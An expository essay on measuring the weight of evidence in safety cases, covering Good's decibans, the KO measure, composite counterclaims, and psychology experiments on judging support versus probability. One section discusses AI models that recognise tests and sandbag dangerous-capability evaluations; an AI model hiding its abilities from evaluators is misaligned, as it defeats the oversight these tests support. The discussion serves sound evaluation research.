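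The scale does matter if someone averages the scores. Suppose one claim has two independent pieces of evidence with likelihood ratios of 10 each, and another has two with ratios of 1,000 and 1. The average in decibans is 10 for the first claim and 15 for the second, while the average KO is 0.82 for the first and 0.50 for the second. The combined likelihood ratios are 100 and 1,000, so the evidence for the second claim is stronger, and averaging KO ranks the claims in the wrong order.

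Halpern and Pucella divide P(E|C) by the sum of the two likelihoods. The result runs from 0 to 1 and ranks evidence in the same order as Good's measure. They chose this family of measures because most others require a prior, which their coin problem does not give. For the passed campaign, the result is 0.98 / 1.18, or 0.83, which is also the undecided assessor's posterior.

KO is twice this number, minus one, which equals twice the shift in probability that the evidence would cause in someone who started at 0.5. A KO of 0.66 does not mean that the claim is 66% probable, even for that person.

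### Passing and failing the same campaign

The two possible results of the monitor's test campaign have very different weights:

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Good's measure (decibans) | KO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.98 / 0.20 = 4.9 | 6.9 | 0.66 |
| Failure | 0.02 / 0.80 = 0.025 | −16.0 | −0.95 |

A failure is stronger evidence against the claim than a pass is for it, because one defective monitor in five passes the test, while only one sound monitor in fifty fails it, through something like a fault in the test rig.

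This depends on the campaign, and the opposite could hold in a different one. If a sound monitor failed 20% of the time and a defective one passed only 2% of the time, a pass would add 16.0 decibans and a failure would subtract 6.9.

To get stronger evidence from passes, engineers should focus on exposing blind spots rather than repairing the rig. If they eliminated every fault in the rig, so that sound monitors always passed, the weight of a pass would rise only from 6.9 to 7.0 decibans. If they instead improved the tests so that defective monitors passed 2% of the time rather than 20%, it would rise to 16.9. Repairing the rig would mainly make failures more conclusive. With a perfect rig, a single failure would show for certain that the monitor had a blind spot, and KO would be −1.

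Turing found a way to check such figures. Good states as a theorem that the expected likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis is exactly 1. If the monitor has a blind spot, the campaign gives a ratio of 4.9 with probability 0.20 and a ratio of 0.025 with probability 0.80, so the expected ratio is 0.98 + 0.02 = 1. If an assessor's figures give any other answer, they contain a mistake.

The expected weight, which averages the decibans instead of the ratios, estimates how useful a test will be before anyone runs it. The expected weight of the campaign is 6.4 decibans in favour of the claim if the monitor is sound, and 11.4 decibans against it if the monitor has a blind spot. Turing proved that, on average, evidence never counts against a true hypothesis, and he used the expected weight to judge beforehand whether a codebreaking procedure would be worth the effort. Safety engineers could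 compare proposed test campaigns in the same way.

A single result can still mislead. Good considered experiments whose weight of evidence is normally distributed, with an average of 16 decibans in favour of the true hypothesis. About one in six such experiments yields less than 4 decibans, and about one in 740 favours the false hypothesis by a factor of more than 100. He found that spread disturbing for radar, where the two hypotheses are that a target is present or absent.

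All these calculations assume that the likelihoods are right. Noé and colleagues describe a way to test this for systems that report log likelihood ratios automatically. If reports of 10 decibans are accurate, they should occur ten times as often when the hypothesis is true as when it is false. Developers of speaker verification systems can check this on large collections of recordings with known speakers. An assessor of a new safety system rarely has a comparable collection of similar systems, some known to be sound and others defective, so the 0.98 and 0.20 usually must rest on an analysis of the tests themselves.

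### Combining several pieces of evidence

If the monitor passes two independent campaigns with the same likelihoods, the likelihood ratios multiply to 4.9 × 4.9, or about 24. Good's measures add, giving 13.8 decibans. KO values cannot simply add, since 0.66 + 0.66 would be off the scale. Converting each value back to a likelihood ratio, multiplying, and converting the product to KO gives the rule for two values a and b:

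combined KO = (a + b) / (1 + ab)

For two passes, the rule gives 1.32 / 1.44, or 0.92. It also handles conflicting evidence, such as a pass and a failure, which together give a KO of −0.78. This is equivalent to the −9.1 decibans found by adding their weights.

Adding decibans makes it easy to see how much a long run of weak evidence weighs. In the earlier flight control example, a failure-free hour is worth about 0.00000004 decibans, so it takes 177 million such hours to match one passed campaign of the monitor.

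It would take three passes to outweigh one failure of the monitor, but offsetting them without investigating the failure would be unwise. The failure loses nearly all its weight if engineers trace it to a broken test rig. If they instead trace it to a hazardous state that the monitor cannot detect, the claim is false, however many tests the monitor passes.

The simple rules require the pieces of evidence to be independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. In Turing's example of the dead man, once we know that the man died of heart failure, learning that he slept on the ground floor must not make it more likely that he died in bed. The same must hold once we know that he died of something else. For the monitor, the two results must be independent if the monitor is sound, and also if it has a blind spot.

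The results don't have to be independent for someone who is unsure which hypothesis is true, and normally they won't be. The sceptic initially gives a pass a probability of 0.28. After one pass, the sceptic is more confident in the monitor and gives a second pass a probability of 0.47, even if the campaigns have nothing in common.

It is hard to make the results independent under the counterclaim. Good notes that simply adding weights of evidence usually requires each hypothesis to fix the probabilities of the results completely. The counterclaim doesn't do this, because it covers any monitor that misses at least one hazardous state, whether its blind spots are large or small.

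Suppose half of defective monitors have a large blind spot and pass any one campaign with probability 0.02, while the other half have a small one and pass with probability 0.38. The average is still 0.20, so the first pass provides 6.9 decibans of evidence, as before. But a defective monitor that has passed once probably has a small blind spot, so its chance of passing again is about 0.36. The second pass provides 4.3 decibans, even if a separate team designed the second campaign and the results are independent for a given blind spot.

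When pieces of evidence are dependent, the assessor has to work out the second likelihood on the assumption that the first result has already occurred. For two results E₁ and E₂ the rule is

weight of E₁ and E₂ together = weight of E₁ + weight of E₂ given E₁

where the last term is the logarithm of P(E₂|E₁, C) / P(E₂|E₁, ¬C). This rule holds however strongly the results depend on each other. The rule for combining KO values also still works, provided that the assessor calculates b from these conditional likelihoods.

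In the earlier near-repeat example, where the second campaign misses 90% of the blind spots the first one missed, a second pass adds only 0.4 decibans, or a KO of 0.04. The two passes together provide 7.3 decibans, and KO rises from 0.66 to 0.68. An assessor who treated the campaigns as independent would claim 13.8 decibans and overstate the odds by a factor of 4.5.

The near-repeat adds little because the first campaign has already ruled out most of the defects that a repeat could find. Testing the states that the first campaign left out could still distinguish a sound monitor from a defective one, but the second campaign mostly leaves them out too.

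In the extreme case, where the same result is counted twice, the second count adds nothing, as Good points out in reply to an objection from Seidenfeld. Suppose someone thinks that two trials have a 5% chance of both succeeding, a 5% chance of both failing and a 90% chance of one success and one failure. The first trial then succeeds. "Both succeed" and "the second succeeds" are now equivalent, yet the first success raised the odds on the former from 1/19 to 1/9 and lowered the odds on the latter from 1 to 1/9. Its weight of evidence is +3.2 decibans for "both succeed" and −9.5 decibans for "the second succeeds". Seidenfeld thought it incoherent for evidence to count both for and against what had become a single belief.

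Good answers that the two hypotheses were not equivalent before the first trial, and that they started from different odds and ended at the same odds. Once the result is known, it has no further weight for either. This answers the charge of incoherence, but the example also shows why a report of the weight of evidence should include what the assessor already knew. Otherwise, two reports about the same belief and result could give weights with opposite signs.

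The order in which evidence arrives affects the weight each item gets but not the total. Suppose that a broad campaign includes every test in a narrow one, and that the monitor gives the same result whenever a test is repeated. If the monitor passes the narrow campaign first, that result gets some weight and passing the broad one adds more. If it passes the broad campaign first, the narrow one adds nothing. A safety case therefore needs to give either one weight for the whole group or a separate weight for each item, along with the other items the assessor took as given.

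Working out these conditional likelihoods by hand is laborious when there are many items. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using software to calculate them with Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain statements depend on each other. They don't recommend putting much faith in the particular numbers, but they think trying a range of them can be enlightening. For the monitor's second campaign, the number to vary is the share of the first campaign's missed blind spots that the second would also miss. A second pass adds 6.9 decibans if that share is 20%, 2.9 if it is 50%, which nearly doubles the odds, and 0.4 if it is 90%.

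## Do these measures remove the need for prior judgements?

Good's measure and KO are attractive to anyone who cannot justify a prior, because their formulas require only P(E|C) and P(E|¬C), not P(C). Bloomfield and Rushby note that such likelihoods are generally easier to estimate than posteriors, since it is easier to say how probable a concrete observation is given a claim about the world than how probable the claim is given the observation. For example, an engineer who knows the test rig can say roughly how often it fails a sound monitor, but nobody has comparable experience of how often monitors of a new design turn out to be sound.

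Some likelihoods follow directly from a statistical hypothesis or from known error rates, as with a coin of stated bias or a well-studied blood test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that everyone should agree on these likelihoods, and that science depends on close agreement about likelihoods in general. If two scientists drew opposite predictions from the same pair of theories, the same result would support one theory for the first scientist and the other theory for the second. Disagreement about priors does less harm, because enough evidence can usually overcome it.

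The monitor's P(E|C) of 0.98 comes close to this standard, since engineers can study the test rig. The 0.20 for P(E|¬C) is much harder to defend, because the counterclaim does not describe a particular monitor, and engineers would need one to work out the chance of passing.

### The counterclaim covers many ways of being unsafe

Suppose that a defective monitor has one of two kinds of fault. With an ordinary fault, it passes the campaign with probability 0.05. With a hidden fault, which the campaign cannot reveal, it passes as often as a sound monitor does, with probability 0.98. The probability of a pass under the counterclaim is then an average of the two:

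P(E|¬C) = 0.05 × P(ordinary|¬C) + 0.98 × P(hidden|¬C)

The weights in this average are the probabilities of each kind of fault, supposing that the monitor is defective. They do not come from the test. They are prior judgements, and the likelihood ratio depends heavily on them:

| Share of hidden faults in ¬C | P(E\|¬C) | Likelihood ratio | Good's measure (decibans) | KO | Ceiling on the ratio after many passes |
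|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 19.6 | 12.9 | 0.90 | none |
| 0.16 | 0.20 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 0.66 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 0.31 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 1.1 |

The 0.20 used for the monitor so far corresponds to a 16% share of hidden faults. Two assessors could agree on every fact about the campaign, both start with a prior of 0.5, and still disagree about this share. A pass would take an assessor who thinks that hidden faults are impossible to 0.95, but it would take one who thinks that they make up 90% of all faults to only 0.52. So the measures remove the need for P(C), the prior probability of the claim as a whole, but they still depend on the relative prior probabilities of the different ways the claim could be false.

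These may be no easier to judge than P(C). The reference-class problem applies to them too, and the record is likely to be worse, because a fault that testing misses shows up only in operation, if at all. Engineers with a long history of similar products can check how many of the faults behind past incidents had gone undetected in testing, but a new type of system has no such history.

Repeating the campaign does not help much either. Repetition never reveals a hidden fault, so with a share of 16% the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/0.16, or 6.25, and two passes already bring it to about 6.2.

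The claim can also be composite, for example that a system fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. If the evidence is 1,000 demands without a failure, a system that never fails is certain to produce this record, while one that fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 produces it with probability 0.37. Under the counterclaim, the probability ranges from just below 0.37 down to zero. The likelihood ratio could be barely above 1 or arbitrarily large, depending on which failure rates the assessor considers plausible under the claim and the counterclaim. A claim about a failure rate therefore has no likelihood until somebody supplies a distribution over the rates.

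These examples list the alternatives, but in practice there may also be faults that nobody has thought of. Philosophers group these into a "catch-all" hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the likelihood of evidence on a catch-all lacks the objectivity of likelihoods on concrete hypotheses. Its remedy is to keep describing new alternatives. Each one takes its share of the prior probability out of the catch-all, which matters less as the list grows. Hazard analysis does something similar in safety engineering, but an assessor must still judge how much probability to leave for faults missing from the list.

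### Systems that may recognise a test

A monitor's blind spot is the same whether or not anyone is testing it, but an AI model may behave differently in a test than in real use if it can detect signs that distinguish the two. It may also perform below its true ability on a test of dangerous skills, which AI researchers call sandbagging.

Suppose the claim is that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, and the evidence is that it failed the test tasks. The counterclaim now covers both capable models that would show their ability on the test and capable models that would not. The second group corresponds to monitors with hidden faults, and the assessor needs to know what share of the counterclaim it makes up. Earlier models are a doubtful guide to this share, because the ability to recognise a test may grow along with other abilities. If the share rose from 16% to 50% between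 one model and its successor, the value of the same test result would fall from 6.9 to 2.8 decibans.

Developers could respond by arguing that the share of capable models that conceal their ability is small, which is an argument about priors, or they could try to make concealment easier to detect. Suppose they add a check that catches 70% of the concealing models that pass the test and never raises a false alarm. The probability that a concealing model passes both the test and the check is 0.98 × 0.3, or about 0.29. If half of capable models conceal their ability, the check raises the likelihood ratio from 1.9 to 5.7. If all of them do, it raises the ratio from 1 to 3.3.

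The second response seems better to me because it makes the disputed share matter less. But the 70% needs its own justification. If the developers measured it on models they trained to hide an ability, it might not hold for a model that came to hide one in some other way.

### Comparing only specific hypotheses

Likelihoodists, including the philosophers Ian Hacking and Elliott Sober and the statistician Richard Royall, conclude that nobody should try to measure how strongly evidence favours a claim over a composite counterclaim. They hold that evidence favours one specific hypothesis over another if the evidence is more probable under the first, and that the ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. Steel (2007), in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory and the Likelihood Principle*, quotes the statistician A. W. F. Edwards as saying that,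 within a statistical model, this ratio contains all the information the data provide about the relative merits of two hypotheses.

A likelihoodist would report that the monitor's pass favours "sound" over "ordinary fault" by a factor of 19.6, but does not favour "sound" over "hidden fault". Anyone who accepts the test's error rates has to accept both results, whatever they think about the share of hidden faults.

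Likelihood ratios can also be unaffected by a researcher's plan for when to stop collecting data. In an example from Steel, one researcher plans to toss a coin 100 times and another plans to toss it until there have been 50 heads. Both get 50 heads in 100 tosses. The probabilities of the two results differ by a factor that is the same for every hypothesis about the coin, so it cancels out of every likelihood ratio. Bayesians therefore usually treat the two results as equivalent evidence. Statisticians of the Neyman–Pearson school do not, because they consider the stopping rule highly relevant.

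Likelihoodism has a serious drawback when the claim is "safe" and the alternative is "unsafe". The person deciding whether to run the plant wants to know how strongly the pass supports the claim that the monitor is sound, but "unsafe" is not a specific hypothesis. The likelihoodist can list the ways of being unsafe and give a likelihood ratio for each, but cannot combine these ratios into one figure without weights.

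The list will also always contain some alternatives that the evidence does not count against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is easy to invent hypotheses that make any given body of evidence certain. For example, a fault that guaranteed a pass would have a likelihood of 1, slightly higher than the 0.98 for soundness. Most such hypotheses are absurd, but likelihoods cannot rule them out, and calling them absurd is a prior judgement. A likelihoodist may fairly reply that the strength of evidence and the plausibility of a hypothesis are separate matters, but a decision about the plant depends on both.

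Good's measure does not give the likelihoodist's verdict in such cases. Suppose an assessor gives probability 0.5 to a sound monitor, 0.42 to an ordinary fault and 0.08 to a hidden fault, which the campaign cannot reveal. After a pass, these become 0.83, 0.04 and 0.13. The pass raises the probabilities of soundness and of a hidden fault because it makes an ordinary fault much less probable. Good's measure is 6.9 decibans for soundness and 2.5 for a hidden fault, although a pass has probability 0.98 under either.

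The gap between 6.9 and 2.5 comes entirely from the priors. If the monitor is not sound, it probably has an ordinary fault, which makes a pass unlikely. If it does not have a hidden fault, it is more likely than not to be sound, so a pass would not be very surprising. Steel finds no compelling argument for or against a Bayesian insisting that evidence confirms two hypotheses equally whenever it is equally probable under both. He does think a Bayesian should accept that if two results have proportional likelihoods across the same set of hypotheses, both results confirm any given hypothesis in that set to the same degree.

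### Using a range of likelihoods

Halpern and Pucella's *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods* keeps the composite hypothesis but gives it a range of weights instead of a single one. In their example, somebody tosses either Alice's coin or Bob's, and it lands heads. Bob's coin is fair. Alice's coin is either double-headed or has a 3/4 chance of landing heads, with no probabilities given for these two possibilities.

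They divide the likelihood under one hypothesis by the sum of the likelihoods under all the hypotheses, as in their example of 20 heads in a row. If Alice's coin were certainly double-headed, the weight in favour of her coin would be 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 2/3. If it might instead be only mildly biased, treating her two possible coins as separate hypotheses and adding up their weights gives the wrong answer. The total would be 4/9 + 1/3, or 7/9, making heads stronger evidence for Alice's coin than if it were certain to land heads.

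The resulting posterior is wrong as well. If the prior for Alice's coin is 0.01, the weight of 7/9 gives a posterior of about 0.034. The true posterior must lie between 0.015, the value if her coin is the biased one, and 0.020, the value if it is double-headed. Halpern and Pucella therefore calculate the weight separately for each possibility and report both, 3/5 and 2/3. Anyone who has a prior for Alice's coin can turn these weights into bounds on the posterior.

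They argue that such cases are common. For example, a robot has to stop if it is within three units of a wall. Its sensor gives the correct distance half the time, reads one unit too high a quarter of the time, and reads one unit too low a quarter of the time. A reading of 4 has a likelihood of 1/2 if the distance is 4, 1/4 if it is 5, and zero if it is greater than 5. "Farther than three units" therefore has no single likelihood, for the same reason that "unsafe" has none.

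Applied to the monitor, the method gives a likelihood ratio between 1 and 19.6, so an assessor who starts at 0.5 would end with a posterior between 0.5 and 0.95. The lower end means that the pass may provide no evidence at all, and repeating the campaign would not raise it. To narrow the range, the assessor has to improve the test, as the check for concealment does, or make a judgement about the share of hidden faults. Judging that the share is at most 16% may be enough, since this guarantees a ratio of at least 4.9. Like the partial priors in conservative Bayesian inference, this bound requires less than a full distribution, but a critic can still reject it.

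Some of the uncertainty may affect both likelihoods at once. Halpern and Pucella mention a sensor that could have come from either of two factories, one of which makes more reliable sensors. Similarly, suppose nobody knows whether the monitor's test rig is on a strict or a lenient setting. On the strict setting, sound monitors pass with probability 0.80 and defective ones with probability 0.05, so the likelihood ratio is 16. On the lenient setting, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.50, so the ratio is about 2. An assessor who took the highest and lowest value of each likelihood separately would get a range from 1.6 to 19.8, but neither setting produces either of those extremes.

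### What the assessor already knows

Background knowledge can even affect whether evidence counts for or against a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby retell an example from Good in which observing a black raven counts against the claim that all ravens are black, though many people would expect it to support the claim, if only slightly. In the example, we know that we live in one of two worlds. One contains 100 black ravens, no ravens of any other colour and a million other birds. The other contains 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. Somebody picks a bird at random from all the birds in our world, and it is a black raven.

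The person would pick a black raven about once in 10,000 draws in the world where all ravens are black, and about once in 1,000 draws in the world with a white raven. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.1, or 10 decibans against the claim that all ravens are black. If the person had picked at random from ravens only, a black one would have been certain in the first world and nearly certain in the second. The observation would then have supported the claim, but by only about 0.004 decibans.

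The same thing could happen with a safety record. Suppose that plants with a sound monitor are well run and have about one emergency shutdown a year, while plants whose monitor misses some hazardous states are badly run and have about ten successful shutdowns a year. An inspector picks a day at random from the log and finds that the monitor shut the plant down correctly. The monitor did what it should, but such a day is ten times as probable at a plant with a defective monitor. Bloomfield and Rushby take the ravens example to show that assessors should be sceptical about evidence and may need to collect more to rule out other explanations. In Good's example, looking at more birds would show how common ravens are. At the plant, the inspector could count the shutdowns over a whole year and look for hazardous states that did not lead to one.

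Background knowledge causes a different problem when it already includes the evidence. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this problem of old evidence in 1980. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and when Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915, physicists regarded this as strong support for the theory. But for someone already certain of E, P(E|C) and P(E|¬C) are both 1. Good's measure, KO and every other confirmation measure are then zero, because learning something one already knows cannot raise any probability.

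Safety assessors often face this situation, since they tend to write or review a case after the tests are over. The usual reply is that they should use the probabilities they would have had without knowing the result. This can be hard. Suppose the plant's owner bought the monitor because it had passed the campaign. If the assessor sets aside the pass but not the purchase, they can infer the pass from the purchase. If they set aside the purchase too, they have to decide what they would have thought about a monitor they might never have heard of.

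Writing down both likelihoods before the test campaign starts would help. Nobody could then adjust the estimate of P(E|¬C) after seeing a pass, and the assessor would be spared the difficult task of imagining what they would have estimated without knowing the result. They would still have to judge the share of hidden faults, but they would do so before knowing which answer would suit the safety case.

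### When favourable evidence lowers confidence

A likelihood also depends on assumptions about the test itself. A common precaution is to support a claim with two lines of argument, or "legs", that rest on different assumptions, so that a mistake in one need not undermine the other. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a probabilistic model to see how much this helps.

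In Littlewood and Wright's model, the claim is that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. In the testing leg, the system handles a long series of demands, and an oracle reports no failures. In the verification leg, engineers successfully verify the system against its specification. Both the oracle and the specification could be wrong. Littlewood and Wright make the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and that any system will pass verification against a wrong specification.

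A second leg can greatly reduce doubt about the claim. Under one set of beliefs, the doubt is about 0.12 with either leg alone and 0.045 with both, but multiplying the two single-leg doubts, as if the legs were independent, would have given only 0.014.

In other cases, seemingly favourable evidence lowers confidence in the claim. In one of their examples, which uses only the testing leg, an expert starts out 99.6% confident in the claim. The system then completes 17,921 tests without a reported failure, and the expert's confidence falls to 66.8%. On Good's measure, this result counts about 21 decibans against the claim, more than the 16 that the monitor lost by failing its campaign.

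The expert's initial beliefs explain this. If the specification was right, the expert expected the system to fail on roughly 1 in 2,500 demands, which is good enough for the claim but should have produced about seven failures in the tests. Seeing no failures was therefore surprising even if the system met the claim, but certain if the oracle was wrong. The test results therefore raise the probability that the oracle is wrong from about 0.6% to 47%. The expert also believed that when the oracle is wrong, the specification is usually wrong too, and that a system built to a wrong specification would probably be very unreliable.

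Adding a second leg can have a similar effect. Littlewood and Wright found that when the correctness of the oracle is very strongly linked to that of the specification, a successful verification can slightly reduce the confidence that testing had provided. With the beliefs they used, a system has an even chance of passing verification if the specification is right and is certain to pass if it is wrong. A successful verification, taken alone, therefore doubles the odds that the specification is wrong. If the oracle is likely to be wrong in the same cases, the successful verification also casts doubt on the test results.

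Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether good news lowers confidence when real experts judge real systems. They searched numerically for such cases, and the beliefs in the example with 17,921 tests are rather peculiar. Even so, an assessor who recorded only "no failures in 17,921 tests" and assumed the oracle worked when estimating the likelihoods would have counted the result strongly in favour of the claim. Engineers could check whether a clean record is good news by planting known faults in a copy of the system and seeing whether the oracle reports the failures they cause.

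## Do people judge evidential support better than probability?

Estimating likelihoods takes judgement, and Bloomfield and Rushby expect some readers to doubt that people can do it well. They answer that humans evolved to weigh evidence, so assessors should not find confirmation measures hard to use. In their view, some well-known errors about probability arise because people report how strongly the evidence supports a claim when asked how probable the claim is. Psychologists have tested these ideas, mostly on students.

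### Rating balls drawn from an urn

Tentori, Crupi, Bonini and Osherson published one of the main experiments in 2007. *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support* (Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez, 2007) compared the experiment's data with nine confirmation measures. For each of 26 participants, the experimenters secretly picked one of two urns at random. Urn A held 30 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn B held 15 black and 25 white. The experimenters then drew ten balls without putting any back, and the participant rated how much each draw counted for or against each urn.

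In this task, a draw can give an urn negative support even though the urn is still probable. If the first four balls are black, the odds on urn A rise from 1 to about 20, a probability of 95%. A white fifth ball then counts against urn A by 4.0 decibans but leaves it 89% probable. Someone judging correctly should therefore give this draw a negative score for support and urn A a high score for probability.

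The table shows how closely the ratings followed some of the measures and the posterior. Each figure is the average of 26 correlations, one per participant, and a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. Z is the change in probability divided by the largest change possible in that direction.

| Quantity compared with the ratings | Ratings for urn A | Ratings for urn B |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.756 | 0.775 |
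| KO | 0.740 | 0.754 |
| P(E\|C) − P(E\|¬C) | 0.730 | 0.745 |
| P(C\|E) − P(C) | 0.573 | 0.589 |
| Posterior, P(C\|E) | 0.488 | 0.508 |

KO matched the ratings much better than the posterior did, so the participants were not simply rating how probable each urn was. Z did slightly better than KO, but the difference was statistically reliable only for urn B, and only barely. The simple increase in probability, P(C|E) − P(C), is also a confirmation measure, but it did not reliably beat the posterior, so the ratings fit some confirmation measures much better than others. Even a correlation of 0.75 leaves more than 40% of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

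The comparison also depends on the scale of each measure. Good's measure ranks evidence in the same order as KO but could correlate differently with the same ratings, so the KO result does not establish that people think in decibans.

### Judging support and probability side by side

The urn data show that people can rate support, but not that they rate it better than probability. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us about Human Reasoning?* summarises a 2016 study in which Tentori, Chater and Crupi compared people's judgments of support with their judgments of probability. They asked 100 male and 100 female undergraduates at University College London whether they had a driving licence, could ski, liked cigars and so on. They used the answers to calculate how probable each characteristic was for a man or a woman, and how strongly a student's sex counted for or against it.

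They then paired each of two pieces of evidence, that a student was male or that the student was female, with 28 hypotheses, making 56 arguments. They balanced the set so that the evidence could support an improbable hypothesis or count against a probable one. For example, suppose that 24% of the men and 8% of the women liked cigars. Learning that a student is male would raise the probability that he likes cigars from 16% to 24%, so the evidence would support a hypothesis that is still probably false.

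A new group of students from the same university judged the probability and the support for all 56 arguments, and did so again 7 to 10 days later. Their judgements of support were closer to the true values than their judgements of probability, and changed less between the two sessions. The support judgements also predicted the direction of the errors in the probability judgements.

Support may have been easier to judge than probability. Someone who knows that men like cigars more than women do can tell which way the evidence points without knowing how many students like cigars. If support is easier to judge, that would still be a good reason to ask assessors about it. A bigger limitation is that the participants were judging students like themselves, about whom they already knew a lot.

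### The Linda problem

The best-known error that this research tries to explain is the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated in a 1983 experiment. They described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Between 80% and 90% of participants ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". This ranking must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

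Participants may have misunderstood the question, taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, or "probable" to mean something like "plausible". Researchers have tried listing the non-feminist bank teller as a separate option, asking people to bet real money, and reminding them that both events must happen for the bet to pay out. According to *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us about Human Reasoning?*, these precautions made the error less common, but it remained widespread.

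People's answer makes more sense if they were judging support. Suppose that 1% of women Linda's age are bank tellers and 0.1% are both bank tellers and active feminists, and that among women who fit her description the figures are 0.5% and 0.3%. The description then halves the odds that Linda is a bank teller (3.0 decibans against) and triples the odds that she is a feminist bank teller (4.8 decibans in favour). The description therefore gives more support to her being a feminist bank teller, although that is still less probable than her being a bank teller.

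Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that this refutes the charge of fallacy. Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2008), in *Probability, confirmation, and the conjunction fallacy*, prove that their explanation holds for various measures of support, but they distinguish it from the claim that people make no mistake. Their position is more convincing, because a good judgement of support is still a wrong answer to a question about probability. A bet on the conjunction can never win when a bet on the single statement would lose, however well the bettor weighed the evidence.

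The description makes it both probable and well supported that Linda is a feminist, so the original problem cannot show which of the two causes the error. Tentori, Crupi and Russo separated them in *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy* (2013). In one version, participants read that O. has a degree in violin performance and chose the most probable of three statements:

- O. is an expert mountaineer.
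- O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

Most participants thought O.'s degree was stronger evidence that O. gave music lessons than that O. owned an umbrella, but they also thought O. was more likely to own an umbrella, since almost everyone does. Music lessons accounted for 83% of the wrong answers and the umbrella for 17%. In another version, M. was Swiss, and the possible additions were that M. could ski or had a driving licence. Skiing accounted for 79% of the wrong answers, although participants judged the licence more probable.

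These results count against theories on which people average the probabilities of the two parts of a conjunction, because the more probable addition should then have led to more errors. However, Schupbach reported three experiments in *Is the conjunction fallacy tied to probabilistic confirmation?* (2012) and concluded that the conditions in the 2008 account had at best a weak effect on whether people committed the fallacy. Tentori and Crupi replied that his results did not undermine their view, and added new data.

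Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues defend a quite different explanation based on quantum probability, which borrows its rules from quantum mechanics and allows a conjunction to be more probable than one of its parts. *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, by Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, offers another, based on noise in people's mental calculations.

The error could easily occur in a safety review. An assessor who has read about heat damage at other plants might think it more probable that the shutdown monitor will miss a hazardous state because its sensor overheats than that it will miss one for any reason.

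### Neglecting the base rate

People also tend to give too little weight to how common something was before the evidence arrived, an error known as base-rate neglect. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a disease that affects 1% of a population. A test detects every case but also comes back positive for 10% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, the 10 who are ill test positive, and so do 99 of the 990 who are healthy. The probability that someone with a positive result is ill is therefore 10/109, or about 9%. When researchers asked people such questions, the average answer was 85%.

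The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.10, or 10, so a positive result provides 10 decibans of evidence and has a KO of 0.82. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that people give a large number to express this strong support, even though the question was about probability.

The average answer is close to the KO value, but we can learn little from this about how people reached it. Someone who ignored the 1% and started from even odds would get 91%. Someone who confused the question with the chance that a healthy person tests negative would say 90%. Whatever the cause, the error can be large. If the sceptic about the shutdown monitor ignored their prior, they would assign a probability of 0.83 after a pass instead of 0.35.

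A rival theory holds that people neglect base rates because they can't see how a base rate causes anything. Krynski and Tenenbaum found that people answered a question about breast cancer screening better when told that harmless cysts caused the false positives. *Effects of causal structure and evidential impact on probabilistic reasoning* (Konuk, Navarre and Mascarenhas, 2024) points out that this change also affected what the test result supports, because a positive result strongly supports the presence of a cyst.

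To separate the two explanations, Konuk and colleagues invented a village that chooses 100 men for a parade and then makes 50 of them leaders. They recruited 400 people online, analysed the answers of 352, and asked how probable it was that a certain leader was young rather than an elder. In every version, 30 of the 50 leaders were young, so the right answer was 60%. The versions differed in how the young men came to be the majority:

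| Young men among the 100 | Young men who became leaders | Elders who became leaders | Weight of "he is a leader" for "he is young" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 43% | 67% | −1.9 decibans |
| 40 | 75% | 33% | +3.5 decibans |

Participants gave higher probabilities in the second case, where the evidence favoured youth, than in the first, where the base rate did. Difficulty with multiplication probably does not explain this, because they could count the young and old leaders in a diagram. Their answers also followed their own estimates of the likelihood ratio more closely than they followed the posteriors implied by all their estimates together.

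Causes did matter, but not in the way Krynski and Tenenbaum had proposed. In some versions, the men became leaders by planting darts in a bull, and one age group was better at it. In others, a bull trampled staffs that the men had left in the ground, so age made no difference to their chances. Participants relied more on the evidence when age had a causal role, and their answers became less accurate. Giving the base rate a causal explanation had no significant effect on accuracy. If this carries over to safety cases, a vivid account of why a sound system passes a test could lead assessors to give the pass too much weight.

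Support affects judgements even when people have only a few seconds to look at unfamiliar material. In *The effect of evidential impact on perceptual probabilistic judgments*, Mangiarulo, Pighin and colleagues (2021) briefly showed 104 students sets of figures, such as black and white circles and triangles. The computer then drew one figure from the set and revealed one of its features, such as its shape. The students predicted the other feature and earned €0.15 for each correct prediction.

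In a set of 12 white circles, 12 black circles, 20 white triangles and 4 black triangles, a circle is equally likely to be black or white. But learning that a figure is a circle supports its being black, because only a third of the figures are black. Mangiarulo and colleagues ran three experiments with different features. Students chose the wrong answer 33%, 30% and 27% of the time when the evidence supported the more probable answer, and 48%, 49% and 53% of the time when the evidence counted against the more probable one.

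In the first two experiments, students favoured the supported answer when they learned the figure's colour or pattern, but not when they learned its shape. In the third, which used curved or straight lines in different directions, they favoured it with either kind of evidence.

### From students to safety assessors

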